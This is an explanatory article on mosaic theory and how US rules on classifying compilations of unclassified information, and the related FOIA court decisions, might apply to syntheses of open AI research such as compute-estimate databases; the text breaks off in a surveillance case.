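# Mosaic theory and the classification of aggregated open AI research

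## Classified information, disclosure law and the mosaic idea

Mosaic theory is the argument that individually harmless facts can damage national security when combined, and that a government may therefore withhold them. The name compares the facts to tiles that show a picture only when put together. Federal agencies in the United States have used this argument to refuse requests for records since at least the 1970s. Under a related provision in the President's rules on classified information, an official can classify a collection of items that are each unclassified. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers regularly produce such collections from published results, including review articles, databases of trends and forecasts of capability. Whether an official could classify one of them depends on rules written mainly for the government's own files.

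### Berthold Jacob and the German army

Writers on intelligence often illustrate the mosaic idea with Berthold Jacob, a German journalist of the 1930s. In the usual telling, Jacob published an account of the German army's organisation, down to its units and commanders. The Gestapo, the Nazi secret police, kidnapped him to find out who had leaked the information, and he told his interrogators that he had taken everything from wedding notices, obituaries and similar items in German newspapers. Much of this is well documented, but there is weaker evidence for the part about the newspapers, which is what makes the story an example of the mosaic idea.

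According to the German Resistance Memorial Center's *Berthold Jacob*, Jacob became a pacifist after serving on the western front in 1918. He wrote articles exposing the secret rearmament of the Reichswehr, as the German armed forces were then called. The articles led to several prosecutions for treason and nine months' imprisonment in a fortress. He left Germany in the summer of 1932 and ran a press service from Strasbourg. In March 1935 the Gestapo used an informer to lure him to Basel, then seized him and took him to Berlin. He spent six months in prison there until Swiss diplomatic pressure and protests by German exiles freed him. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Troops Guard Basle Court As Trial of Nazi Kidnaper Opens* gives the term as seven months and adds that Switzerland had threatened to go to the World Court. Nazi agents kidnapped Jacob again in Lisbon in 1941, and he died in 1944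 as a result of his imprisonment.

Jacob (1936) published *Das neue deutsche heer und seine führer* ("The New German Army and Its Leaders") in Paris, with a rank list of the army as it stood in mid-August 1936. The first kidnapping, by the Gestapo, was seventeen months earlier, so this book cannot have provoked it. An earlier article may have, since he had written about rearmament for years. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Believe Nazis Shot Jewish Writer*, relaying the New York Herald Tribune, also mentioned his rearmament reports in particular among the writings that the Nazis considered a menace.

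Reporters at the time did not think Jacob worked from newspapers alone, either. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Swiss Arrest Nazi Suspect in Kidnaping* attributes his knowledge of events in Germany to information constantly sent by friends who had stayed there, and reports that those friends were arrested a day after he disappeared. These dispatches need some caution too, since one of them passed on a fear that he was already dead. A patient reader could certainly assemble part of a rank list from printed notices, and Jacob may well have done so. An outsider could not tell from the finished list alone which details came from public sources, but the contemporary evidence points to a mixture of open and private ones, which makes him a weaker example of the mosaic idea than his reputation suggests.

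### Who may classify, and on what grounds

Classification is the formal act by which the US government makes information secret. Congress has passed some statutes on the subject, including a separate regime for nuclear weapons information, but it has left most of the rules to the President, who sets them by executive order. The Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* lists twenty such orders between 1940 and 2009. The last of them, President Obama's *Executive Order 13526, Classified National Security Information* (2009), sets the conditions that agencies apply today.

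A President can replace such an order at any time. *Exemption 1*, a guide from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press for people who request government records, treats this one as the governing order. The Public Interest Declassification Board, a federal body that advises the President on releasing old secrets, met on 10 November 2026, and the notice of that meeting, *PIDB Executive Session Held on November 10, 2026* (brogers, 2026), doesn't mention a successor. There is no sign of a replacement as of December 2026, but this doesn't confirm that the order is still in force, so anyone with a live dispute should check the Federal Register first.

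Under section 1.1 of the order, an official may classify information for the first time only if four conditions hold together:

1. The person classifying it is an original classification authority, that is, an official with the power to decide for the first time that something is secret (an "original classifier" for short).
2. The US government owns the information, produced it or had it produced, or controls it.
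3. The information belongs to at least one of eight subject categories. Military plans, intelligence methods and foreign relations are among them. The two closest to AI research are "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security" and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems, infrastructures and projects that bear on national security.
4. The original classifier determines that unauthorised disclosure "reasonably could be expected" to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

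The second condition, government control, is the obvious obstacle to classifying AI research, because companies and universities produce most of the published work. The fourth condition is loose. An official must reasonably expect harm to national security, meaning the national defence and foreign relations of the United States, and be able to describe that harm. The condition sets no probability or minimum size for the harm.

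The level of classification depends on the expected damage from disclosure. Information is Confidential if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause damage, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave. An official in significant doubt between two levels must choose the lower one. An official in significant doubt about whether to classify at all must not classify, but Obama added that this rule creates no rights that a court can enforce.

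The power to make these decisions belongs to the President, the Vice President, agency heads and others whom the President designates, who can delegate it in writing to named officials or positions. Delegations must stay at the minimum that the work requires, and original classifiers must train every year on avoiding over-classification or lose the power until they do. ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* summarises an August 2026 Air Force notice that put the number of original classifiers in the hundreds and attributed high error rates and frequent over-classification to their outdated tools.

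Most people who mark documents as classified are derivative classifiers. They carry an existing marking into a new document when they copy or summarise classified material, or they apply a classification guide that an original classifier has approved. A contractor who summarises a Secret report must mark the summary Secret, but somebody who summarises fifty public papers has no marking to carry over. Unless an approved guide already covers the result, only an original classifier can classify it. Under Obama's executive order, contractors or grantees who believe that their own new work needs classification must protect it and send it to the agency with the relevant expertise, which then has 30 days to decide.

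The order also bars officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking or error, to spare anyone embarrassment, or to restrain competition, and from classifying basic scientific research that is "not clearly related to the national security". People who lawfully hold a classified document may challenge its status inside the government and appeal to a panel of senior officials from several agencies. Still, Lauren Harper, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, calls over-classification one of the "most pernicious failures of modern governance" and blames administrations of both parties. Even the Pentagon's deputy head, Steve Feinberg, wrote in October 2026 that outdated procedures were leading to incorrect classifications.

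### How a requester sues for a classified record

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets any person ask a federal agency for its records, and the agency must release them unless an exemption applies. Exemption 1 covers records that an executive order authorises agencies to keep secret in the interest of national defence or foreign policy, if they are "in fact properly classified" under that order. Marking a record as classified is not enough, because the agency must also have met the order's conditions and followed its procedures. Exemption 1 does not cover unclassified records, however sensitive an agency thinks they are. *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws*, from CBS News, describes a Pentagon legislative proposal that would let the defence secretary withhold what the government calls controlled unclassified information.

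A case begins when someone asks for a record and the agency refuses all or part of it. The agency must remove the exempt parts and release the harmless ones, a duty known as segregability. It can also classify a record after the request arrives if it has never officially released the information. It must do this document by document, and the agency's head, the deputy or the senior official in charge of classification must take part in the work or direct it. The requester can appeal within the agency and then sue in federal court.

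In court the agency carries the burden of proof, and the judge in theory decides the matter afresh. But the requester has not seen the record and can hardly argue about what is in it. The main evidence is normally an affidavit, a sworn statement in which an agency official describes the withheld material in general terms and explains what harm its release would do. Judges defer to these statements by giving them "substantial weight". According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, an agency will probably win if its affidavit is plausible, reasonably specific, logically connected to the exemption and not contradicted by other evidence. The agency can also lose that advantage if there are signs that it classified the material in bad faith.

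The CIA withheld 52 photographs and videos of Osama bin Laden's death and burial, arguing that they could inflame al-Qaeda sympathisers and feed anti-American propaganda. The court accepted this, although the harm lay in the future and depended on how strangers would react. In 2019, in a suit brought by CNN, a federal judge in Washington, James Boasberg, rejected the FBI's claim that disclosure would harm foreign relations. The Bureau had not explained how releasing the redacted words would cause that harm, and Boasberg refused to supply the explanation himself.

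A judge who is uneasy with the affidavits can read the records in private (*in camera* review). Judges are most likely to do this when the documents are few or the public interest is strong, and one court did so for CIA records related to the Kennedy assassination. The review can change the outcome, as when another court read FBI records and found that the Bureau had blacked out unclassified information in a document about a public seminar.

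Requesters may also argue that the information is already public, but they must then point to specific public material that duplicates what the agency is withholding. This is difficult when the agency makes a mosaic claim, because each fact may be public even though no public document combines them. A FOIA suit decides only whether the agency must release its own record, not whether a private author may publish a compilation of public sources.

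### Mosaic theory, compilation and association

Jameel Jaffer (2010), a civil liberties lawyer, wrote in *The Mosaic Theory* that the theory is uncontroversial as a description of how seemingly insignificant information may become significant in combination with other information. It becomes controversial when the government uses it to justify withholding records, silencing people who would otherwise have a right to speak, or collecting information that citizens would otherwise keep to themselves. Someone can accept the description and still doubt that it justifies much, since almost any fact might combine with some other fact. The term "mosaic theory" also refers to two different things: the Fourth Amendment doctrine that prolonged surveillance can amount to a search, and stock analysts' practice of building an investment view from many small pieces of information.

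A compilation is narrower than a mosaic. *Classification of Compilations of Information*, a chapter on classification practice first published as an article in 1992, defines it as "an orderly arrangement of preexisting materials" from many sources in one document. The executive order permits an original classifier to classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals a further link that the individual items do not. A mosaic claim needs no such document. An agency can refuse to release a single innocuous fact on the ground that a foreign intelligence service might combine it with facts it already holds, and nobody outside the government can then check what the combination would supposedly reveal.

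Association, the third term, refers to a link that is itself sensitive. A metal may be ordinary and a weapons programme publicly known, but the fact that the programme uses that metal may be classified. The chapter's unnamed author insists that many supposed compilations are really associations, and that confusing the two explains much of the disagreement among classification specialists.

### Open AI research and its syntheses

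Open AI research includes papers on how researchers built and trained their systems, and models that some developers release as files of trained numerical parameters for anyone to download and run. It also includes benchmark scores, which measure how well a model does on a standard set of test questions or tasks, and estimates of compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Outsiders make these estimates because developers often don't disclose the figure.

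A synthesis is a work that selects, combines and interprets such material. A current example is the public database of notable AI models that Epoch AI, a research institute, maintains, with estimates of training compute for many of the entries and trend lines that its staff draw from them. One standard way to make such an estimate multiplies four quantities:

training compute ≈ number of chips × training time in seconds × peak operations per second per chip × share of that peak actually achieved

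Suppose, with invented figures, that a company states in a press release that it trained a model on 10,000 chips and in a technical paper that training took 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds). The chip maker's data sheet lists a peak of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second per chip. If an estimator judges from experience that such runs achieve about 35% of the peak, the estimated total is roughly 2.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The first three numbers are public, the fourth is expert judgment, and the total appears in none of the sources.

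That last feature puts the database in a particular class. *Classification of Compilations of Information* distinguishes an arrangement of facts that a clerk could prepare, such as a directory or a table of road distances, from a compilation to which an expert has added substantive value by choosing the reliable data or commenting on it. It places scientific review articles in the second group. An alphabetical list of published benchmark scores would be close to the directory. A roadmap that uses those scores and the compute estimates to predict what the next generation of models will be able to do is much further from it, and contains claims that its author was the first to make.

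## When unclassified items may be classified together

Under section 1.7(e) of *Executive Order 13526*, individually unclassified items may be classified together only if the compilation reveals "an additional association or relationship" that meets the order's ordinary standards for classification and is not already revealed by the individual items.

### The tests in section 1.7(e)

The clause applies only if the compilation reveals a relationship that a reader of the separate entries would miss. For example, one unclassified travel record might show an engineer visiting a shipyard in March, and an unclassified purchase order might show the same yard buying an unusual alloy in April. Someone who reads them side by side may work out what the engineer went there to build, and an official could treat the link between the visit and the purchase as the additional relationship. A complete, well-indexed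 list does not qualify just because it may save a foreign analyst months of work.

The relationship must then meet the same four conditions as any other secret, including government control. On the natural reading, the government must own, control or have produced the relationship itself, since that is what the official is classifying. It isn't enough that the separate items came from government files. A compiled work that the government neither owns, controls nor produced therefore falls outside the clause, whatever it reveals.

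The implementing rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Classified National Security Information* (2010), state this test slightly differently. They require the compiled information to meet the standards in section 1.2 of the order, which covers the three levels of secrecy and the damage associated with each. The government control requirement is in section 1.1. An agency would have a weak argument if it relied on this cross-reference to claim that expected damage is enough to classify a compilation, because the rules implement the order, and the order requires its standards without exception.

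The last test excludes relationships that a single item already reveals. If one memo in the collection states the link outright, an official can't use section 1.7(e) to classify the collection while leaving that memo unclassified. If the link warrants classification, the memo itself should be classified.

Under the implementing rules, classification by compilation is normally a derivative act, but the preparer must refer any new aspect that meets the criteria for classification to an original classifier. Every paragraph on a page may be marked (U), for unclassified, while the page as a whole is marked Secret, so the document must include clear instructions on when the portions make up a classified compilation and when they don't. The classifier need not write down the expected damage at the time, but must be able to do so if someone later challenges the decision or asks for the record.

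*The FOIA and Classified National Security Information* (Allard and Robinson 2019), a set of training slides by Defense and State Department officials, distinguishes compilations from mosaics by when the problem arises. A compilation problem arises when an agency creates a record, such as a dated list of all the intelligence studies done in a given period. A mosaic problem arises when an agency is about to release records, such as everything unclassified about arms sales to a friendly country, and decides that a knowledgeable reader could work out something classified from them. Section 1.7(e) fits the list of studies well but the arms-sales records less well, because no one compiles those records before the requester does.

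### The 1982 order and the Pentagon's "added factor"

The compilation clause predates the Obama order. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, has quoted the same sentence from its 2003 predecessor. A looser version appeared in President Reagan's order, *National Security Information* (1982), which required original classifiers to consider whether disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause damage "either by itself or in the context of other information".

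*An Overview of Executive Order 12356* (Schroeder, 1982) described this phrase as "specific recognition" that disclosure can do harm in combination with other information, and called it the mosaic theory of classification. Schroeder was a senior Justice Department lawyer and prepared the overview with the office responsible for implementing the order, so the overview is good evidence of what officials took the phrase to mean. He also wrote that nothing in the order was meant to permit classifying additional material. If he was right on both points, the phrase put an existing practice into words and gave government lawyers something to cite in court.

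The 1982 phrase let an official classify a single innocuous fact because of what it would reveal alongside others. Section 1.7(e) instead lets an official classify the compilation while the individual items stay unclassified. The classification standards of the 2009 order omit the 1982 phrase. An official predicting the damage from a disclosure can still consider what adversaries already know, but the text now gives less explicit support for classifying a single fact on mosaic grounds than Reagan's order did.

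In August 1982 the Defense Department wrote its own rule that a compilation of unclassified items should normally stay unclassified, but that in unusual circumstances the combination might provide "an added factor that warrants classification". The phrase is vague, and one specialist's example of an added factor was a set of items that become classified when associated with one another. The Department had also asked for a new category in that year's executive order, covering vulnerabilities and capabilities, partly to have a specific basis for classifying how ready Army units were to fight. That category remains in the current order.

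The Department of Defense's *DoD Information Security Program* (2012) replaced the regulation that contained the "added factor" rule. A later manual (Department of Defense, 2025) has separate headings for analysing associations and for analysing whether the government can protect the information at all. A classification officer had written a critique centred on those two questions more than thirty years earlier.

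### Quist's rule for mere collections

The officer was Arvin Quist, who worked at the K-25 site in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and wrote *Classification of Compilations of Information* for the Department of Energy in June 1991. He thought most classified compilations were evidence of an earlier mistake, because if combining unclassified items reveals a secret, somebody should have classified at least one of them in the first place.

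Quist accepted that a document may be classified if it reveals a secret association between two unclassified facts. He objected to classifying collections that reveal no such association, where the compiler has only gathered and arranged the material. He proposed that nobody should classify a collection if every component, including the contextual information, is unclassified and the compiler has added nothing of substance.

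Quist supported the rule mainly with the keystone principle. In the Department of Energy's version, officials must not divide information classified under the Atomic Energy Act into components that are all unclassified. He compared this to cutting up a secret photograph. Officials may release many of the pieces, but they must keep back one or more key pieces, or anyone could reassemble the picture. So if officials have correctly marked every piece unclassified, the assembled picture contains no secret.

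The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme before the Department of Energy existed, had reached the same conclusion by 1958. A 1959 bulletin dealt with the harder case of shipping and production records. A record of one shipment may be too small to matter, while a year's records add up to a secret figure. The Commission decided to classify enough of the individual records that nobody could work out the total from the rest. In 1950, however, it had told a contractor to give Top Secret protection to whole files of Secret documents if a reader could calculate Top Secret information from them. Quist considered this instruction improper.

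To apply the keystone principle, an official has to judge each item against everything already available. Quist wrote that classifiers must always assume a reader who is highly qualified in the field and thoroughly familiar with all the related information that the government has issued as unclassified. Officials who judge items one at a time will miss the connections between them. Quist suspected that the Defense Department was prone to this because it marks each paragraph of a document separately, and then has to invoke compilation to correct errors caused by that practice. He admitted that this was an oversimplification.

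One of his examples was a set of unclassified titles of Defense Department research projects. The Department classified the set because it showed the direction of military research. Quist replied that if the direction is secret, the Department should classify enough of the titles to hide it. Otherwise an adversary can collect the titles and see the direction without the compilation.

His other arguments are less persuasive. He claimed that unclassified items fail the government control requirement because agencies don't lock them up or mark them. But the order also covers information that the government owns or produced, so an Army report left on an open shelf still meets the requirement. He also pointed out that copyright protects a compilation of public facts only when the compiler exercised judgment, and that a combination of ordinary workshop practices becomes a trade secret only when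 the combination is unique. These comparisons support his distinction between clerical and expert work. They also show that the law already treats some combinations of public elements as secret, which weakens the claim that the idea is incoherent.

### Why harms of zero can add up to something

Quist also offered an arithmetic argument against classifying compilations of unclassified items. The executive order grades secrets by the damage their disclosure would do, which suggests a scale on which a Confidential item might have a damage of 1. An unclassified item has a damage of 0, since otherwise an official should have classified it. The damages of any number of unclassified items therefore sum to 0, so a compilation of them is harmless and should not be classified.

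The argument assumes that the damage done by several items together equals the sum of the damage each does alone. That assumption is false in general, and one bit of information is enough to show it. Let the secret, *s*, be 1 if a submarine sails tonight and 0 if it stays in port. An officer tosses a fair coin and records the result as another bit, *a*. He then sets a further bit, *b*, to 0 if *a* and *s* match and to 1 if they differ. This operation is called exclusive-or, and applying it again to *a* and *b* gives back the secret:

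| *a* | *b* | *s* = *a* exclusive-or *b* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 (stays) |
| 0 | 1 | 1 (sails) |
| 1 | 0 | 1 (sails) |
| 1 | 1 | 0 (stays) |

Suppose that an observer starts out thinking the submarine equally likely to sail or stay. Learning *a* changes nothing, because *a* is only a coin toss. Learning *b* alone changes nothing either. If *b* is 1, then either the coin showed 0 and the submarine sails, or the coin showed 1 and it stays, and the coin makes these equally likely. In symbols,

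P(*s* = 1 | *a*) = P(*s* = 1 | *b*) = 1/2,

but an observer who has both bits knows *s* for certain. Cryptographers use the same construction on purpose, to split a key between two people so that neither can use it alone.

If D is the damage from disclosure, then D(*a*) and D(*b*) are both 0, but D(*a* and *b* together) is the whole damage of revealing the sailing. Labeling each item "unclassified" sets the damage from disclosing it alone but doesn't determine the damage from disclosing both. Quist recognized that damages can overlap. He noted, when discussing collections of classified items, that a list of 100 codes for the same computer system would do barely more harm than one code. But by setting associations aside, he had excluded the reverse case, in which items do more harm together than apart. His sum is zero only because he had already removed the examples in which it isn't.

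He conceded one other gap. Suppose officials must weigh the damage from releasing each item against the benefit to the public. Ten items would each do 1 unit of damage and provide 2 units of benefit, but the benefit is the same one every time. Each item passes on its own, even though releasing all ten would do 10 units of damage for a total benefit of 2.

The keystone principle resolves the submarine case easily. It forbids dividing a secret into unclassified components, as the officer has done, so he must withhold either *a* or *b*. If the public doesn't know how the two bits are related, he could withhold that fact instead, which is one way to understand Quist's insistence on counting contextual information among the components. If *a* is already public, Quist's assumption about the expert reader implies that releasing *b* would reveal the sailing, so the officer must now classify *b*,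 although it would have been harmless before *a* was released. The damage an item does depends on what people already know, and the sum argument doesn't account for this.

The principle is a rule about how officials ought to mark the pieces. It treats every case in which unclassified items combine into a secret as a marking error, so it can't prove that such cases never occur. It is also useful only while someone can still withhold a piece. If two agencies have published *a* and *b* without consulting each other, no keystone is left to withhold. Section 1.7(e) would let an official classify an internal memo that combines them, but anyone who has read both publications could write the same memo.

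Quist's argument also assumes that an adversary can obtain any unclassified information. That is often untrue, because agencies hold many unclassified records that they never publish. If the items appear together only in the compilation, and the agency has released none of them, classifying the compilation may provide real protection. His objection is strongest when the components are already published.

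### The missile-silo puzzle

In 1982, E. Smith described a hypothetical guide in a journal for classification managers. Under it, the location of one American missile silo is unclassified, but the locations of all of them, say 500, are classified. Quist repeated the example in a note and left open whether a list of 23, 498 or 499 locations would be classified.

Adding up the damage gives an answer of sorts. Elsewhere in his report Quist tried out a scale on which a Confidential item does a damage of 1 and a Secret item 100. Suppose that the full list of silos belongs exactly at 100 and that each location contributes equally, which makes 0.2 per silo:

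| Locations on the list | Total damage | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | Unclassified |
| 23 | 4.6 | Confidential |
| 499 | 99.8 | Confidential |
| 500 | 100 | Secret |

With these invented figures, a list becomes Confidential at five silos. The calculation shows another weakness in the sum of zeros. The damage from a single silo is too small for an official to expect, but it is not zero, and enough small amounts add up to a large one. The calculation also sets a sharp boundary between 499 and 500, although almost nothing changes for an attacker there.

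The assumption that each location contributes equally to the damage is hard to defend. A country that wants to destroy the whole force before it can launch gains little from 23 locations and nearly everything from 499, so most of the damage comes from the later additions to the list. But if the silos stand in a regular pattern, 23 locations might be enough to predict the rest, and most of the damage would come from the early ones. Smith's guide doesn't specify how to classify the lists in between because it doesn't identify the secret. The secret could be the pattern, the total, the fact that the list is complete, or the ability to strike most of the force at once, and each would imply a different threshold for classification.

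The keystone principle leads to a blunter result. If the location of any one silo is unclassified, so is the location of every other, and anybody can collect all 500 one at a time. If the danger begins at 100 locations, officials must classify at least 401 and choose which ones, which they can't do with a guide that treats all the silos alike. Section 1.7(e) raises a different difficulty, since a partial list of 23 silos seems to contain 23 locations and no additional relationship. A complete list also reveals that there are no other silos.

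Real guides have had the same defect. Quist described guidance on secure communications equipment that left individual inventory reports unclassified but classified a "substantially complete" list for a facility. He asked whether that meant 75% of the items, or 85%, 95% or 99%. The clerk marking the list must pick a figure, which is an original classification decision that the clerk has no authority to make. Current rules require guides to state precisely which information needs protection, and "substantially complete" does not meet that standard.

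Quist considered a similar question, whether 100 different Confidential items should together be classified as Secret. He thought the idea was sound in theory but rejected it as impractical. An employee cleared only for Confidential nuclear information could read one report with 60 such items and another with 50 different ones, and then possess Secret information without the clearance for it. The security office would have to decide whether to raise the employee's clearance or discipline whoever had supplied the second report.

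### Labour and expertise

Officials sometimes classify information that an adversary could find out unaided, because secrecy makes the adversary spend people and money on finding it. Quist considered whether this reasoning justified an exception for compilations that took substantial effort to produce. The Manhattan Project had used 15 person-years of work as a guideline for substantial effort when considering what to declassify.

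He rejected the exception, arguing that the principle had always applied to results that required scientific or technical skill. Measuring how a metal behaves takes a trained scientist even when the method is well known, while compiling a collection takes only patience. He added that most American courts did not protect labour alone by copyright.

His argument is weak here. An adversary who saves fifteen years of work gains the same time whether the workers would have been physicists or clerks. The wording of section 1.7(e) better supports his conclusion, because saved labour isn't an association or a relationship. An official who wants to classify a collection that was laborious to compile still has to find something new that it reveals under the current order.

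Collections that contain expert judgment were a different matter for Quist, and he thought the ordinary rules already covered them. An official examines what the expert added and may classify the work in any of these cases:

- The added information is itself secret.
- The added information becomes secret when joined to the existing material.
- The existing material becomes secret when joined to the added information.

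A reviewer might summarize published tests on fifty alloys. If he corrects a published figure using a classified experiment, the correction is classified on its own. If he calls one alloy "the suitable one", the remark means little by itself, but alongside the test results it may reveal a design choice. If he names the weapon the alloys are meant for, the published table may become sensitive because it is now linked to that weapon.

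Guidance from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian nuclear plants, gives two examples of factors that can make a compilation of unclassified information classified. The information may be complete for its purpose, or it may represent an official evaluation. The second factor depends on who did the compiling. An agency that endorses a set of published figures reveals to an adversary what the government believes, while an outsider who chooses the same figures does not. Much of the reason to protect a government compilation may therefore be that it reveals the government's own judgment, which a private compiler can't disclose by accident.

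### Critics and practice inside the government

A Defense Department committee criticized the classification of compilations long before Quist wrote. The Secretary of Defense set it up in 1956, under former Assistant Secretary Charles Coolidge, to study classification in the Department. Its other members were four retired senior officers, one each from the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps. The committee cited the classification of compiled unclassified data as an example of the Department's "attempt to do the impossible", by which it meant keeping information classified after it could no longer be withheld. The criticism is harder to dismiss because the members had long experience of handling secrets and no obvious interest in weakening secrecy.

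The Department continued the practice, and courts later accepted its reasoning in disputes over records. On 21 July 2008 the Chief of Naval Operations issued a dozen instructions on the Navy's classification guides, covering subjects from undersea warfare to intelligence cover and deception. In each, the Chief told classifiers to "consider classification by compilation" when updating the guides, because of the large volume of data on Navy networks and websites. The Federation of American Scientists, which reported the instructions, called classification by compilation disputed and easy to misuse because it involves even more subjective judgment than ordinary classification.

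The Navy's worry was reasonable, because networks make it easy to search and combine records that once sat in separate filing cabinets. Dealing with compilations in the guides is also better than leaving them to whoever marks a document, since an official with the proper authority then makes the decision in advance. But a large volume of data isn't in itself a relationship between items, so a guide that classified a collection only for its size would go beyond the clause, which had the same wording in 2008 as it has now.

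### Pooled data in Chinese and British rules

China's revised Law on Guarding State Secrets, in force since 1 May 2024, treats the problem as one of data management. Secrecy authorities must set up controls against leaks caused by pooling or linking data, and state bodies and other organisations must strengthen their protection of data that become state secrets once pooled or linked. The law assumes that individually harmless data can become secret when combined, which Quist disputed. Unlike the American rules, its provision on pooled data does not require a compilation to reveal an additional relationship, so officials have less to prove and outsiders have fewer grounds for objecting.

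British policy is closer to a middle course. The 2018 edition of the Cabinet Office's Government Security Classifications says that losing a large set of records usually does more harm than losing one of them, especially when the records contain personal data. It normally calls for extra protective measures without a change in classification. Officials should consider a higher classification only if the accumulation creates a more sensitive asset. The Cabinet Office has revised its policy since 2018, and English versions of the Chinese law have no legal force, so anyone relying on either text should check the official version.

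In the case of Smith's silos, the British approach would let an agency protect the list of 23 more carefully than a single address without having to decide whether the 23 locations together amount to a secret. But the agency can protect only its own copies, so extra safeguards on a government database would not affect a list that someone outside the government compiled from public sources.

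## How courts came to accept mosaic claims

In 1972 a federal appeals court gave an early statement of the mosaic idea in a dispute over what a former CIA officer could publish. By 1987 judges had applied it to the titles of policy memoranda, the readiness ratings of Army units, the names of universities and a bibliography of military research. Four of the seven main decisions were disputes over Exemption 1. In the other three, judges enforced an employment contract, applied a rule of evidence that protects state secrets, and interpreted a statute about intelligence sources. Judges freely used reasoning from one kind of case in another, including the standard for reviewing an official's prediction of harm.

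### A former CIA officer's contract

Victor Marchetti worked for the CIA from 1955 to 1969 and became executive assistant to its deputy director. When he joined, he signed an agreement not to reveal classified information without the Director's written permission. After resigning, he published a novel about an invented intelligence agency and an article in *The Nation* that criticised the CIA. In March 1972 he sent *Esquire* and six other publishers an account of his experiences, which the government said contained classified information. A district court ordered him to show the CIA anything he wrote about intelligence, including fiction, thirty days before he released it to anyone.

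Marchetti appealed, arguing that the First Amendment's protection of free speech ruled out such censorship in advance. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and some neighbouring states, decided the case in *United States of America v. Victor L. Marchetti* (1972). Chief Judge Haynsworth upheld the agreement because Marchetti had learned the secrets in a position of trust and had promised to keep them. But he held that the government could not use an employee's promise to suppress information that was unclassified or officially disclosed, and he narrowed the order accordingly. If the CIA refused permission, Marchetti could go to court, where the judge would decide only whether the information was classified and whether an earlier disclosure had made it public.

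Haynsworth barred judges from asking whether the CIA should have classified the information at all, because he thought they could not learn enough about foreign intelligence to tell. He wrote that the significance of one item may depend on knowledge of many others, so a fact that looks trivial to an outsider may matter greatly to an official with a broad view. This is the mosaic idea, but Haynsworth used it to settle who should decide about information that the CIA had already classified. He didn't suggest that the government could suppress unclassified facts because of what they might reveal together. Judge Craven agreed with the result but thought courts should be able to review classifications. He would have presumed each one reasonable unless the challenger proved otherwise by clear and convincing evidence.

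In 1974 Congress went further than Craven on government records, amending FOIA so that judges decide for themselves whether an agency has properly classified a record. President Ford had objected that courts lacked the expertise. Members of Congress who negotiated the final text wrote in their report that judges should give "substantial weight" to the agency's affidavit. Haynsworth's rule against review therefore lasted two years in FOIA cases, though his explanation for it lasted much longer.

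### Two lists and two results

The Defense Department used to publish the *Technical Abstract Bulletin*, a bibliography of research reports prepared for it. In the mid-1970s it withheld the indexes to the 19 July 1974 issue. Most of the reports in them were unclassified, and officials had reworded the titles of the classified ones so that every title was unclassified. The Department had nevertheless classified the document as a whole Confidential, and it relied on Exemption 1 when a requester named Florence sued.

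In *Florence v. United States Department of Defense* (1976), Judge June Green of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ordered the Department to release every unclassified entry in a classified document. She did not decide whether the Department had properly classified the document, because in her view FOIA's segregability requirement settled the case. The order covered all the titles, so the Department released the entire document, according to Quist's *Classification of Compilations of Information*.

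Green's ruling, which is barely a page long, would leave a compilation claim with nothing to protect. If an agency must release every unclassified entry, the requester ends up with the whole list. She didn't explain why the duty to release harmless parts should extend to every entry when the Department was worried about releasing them together.

Two years later, in *Halperin v. National Security Council* (1978), another judge of the same court, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, reached the opposite result. Morton Halperin had worked for the National Security Council (NSC), which advises the President on foreign and defence policy, and had helped design its system of numbered memoranda. Officials used some memoranda to gather information and recommendations for the President and others to record his decisions. Halperin asked for the number and title of every memorandum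 since 20 January 1969. No such lists existed, so the NSC's staff compiled two and classified both Secret. They also classified some of the individual titles.

Several officials swore affidavits that release would do harm. Jeanne Davis, the NSC's staff secretary, wrote that the lists would show what occupied the highest level of government, where senior officials disagreed, and which documents foreign spies should go after. Philip Habib of the State Department pointed to the timing and sequence of the titles. Richard Lehman of the CIA feared that even an unclassified title could start rumours, which the government could hardly refute while the memorandum stayed secret. At the judge's suggestion, Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, reviewed the lists again in December 1977. He declassified some titles but kept both lists classified Secret.

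The government conceded that releasing a few of the titles would do no damage, and argued from their combined effect. Halperin replied that the lists would mislead a foreign analyst who relied on them, since the President made many decisions outside the memorandum system. He offered to study the lists under a court order of secrecy and give the judge his opinion. Judge Oberdorfer declined because he thought Halperin was disputing a policy judgment and had raised no specific issue of fact. He saw no justification for substituting a judge's or former official's opinion for the judgment of the officials responsible for foreign policy. He also declined to read the lists himself, writing that there was no reasonable way to "slice the list thin enough" to remove the danger and still have a list.

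Oberdorfer seems to have worried most about the order of the titles. He wrote that even without the numbers and the classified titles, the document would show the sequence of presidential decisions. In a note, he left Halperin free to request any unclassified document that listed the titles in "scrambled" order, but added that a court could not make the agency write one. Scrambling would not have met Davis's objection that the unclassified titles together showed which kinds of issue gravely concerned the government. The ruling therefore leaves unclear whether the secret was the order of the titles or the range of subjects, which a requester would need to know to propose a harmless version.

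Quist tried to reconcile the decision with his rule against classifying a mere collection of unclassified items. He argued that the compiler had added something of substance by listing the titles chronologically with their dates. But the memoranda already had numbers, so a clerk could have put them in order. The lists were therefore a mere collection by Quist's own definition, and the case better supports the conclusion that clerical work can sometimes reveal an important pattern.

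### From state secrets to Army readiness

The best-known judicial statement of the mosaic idea comes from a surveillance case. Twenty-seven people and organisations that had opposed the Vietnam War sued officials of the National Security Agency (NSA) and other bodies, alleging that the NSA had intercepted their international messages without warrants. The NSA had received lists that included about 1,200 Americans from other agencies and had sent back about 2,000 reports. The Secretary of Defense refused to confirm or deny that the NSA had acquired any plaintiff's messages. He invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets the government keep military and diplomatic secrets out of a lawsuit even when the other side can't prove its case without them.

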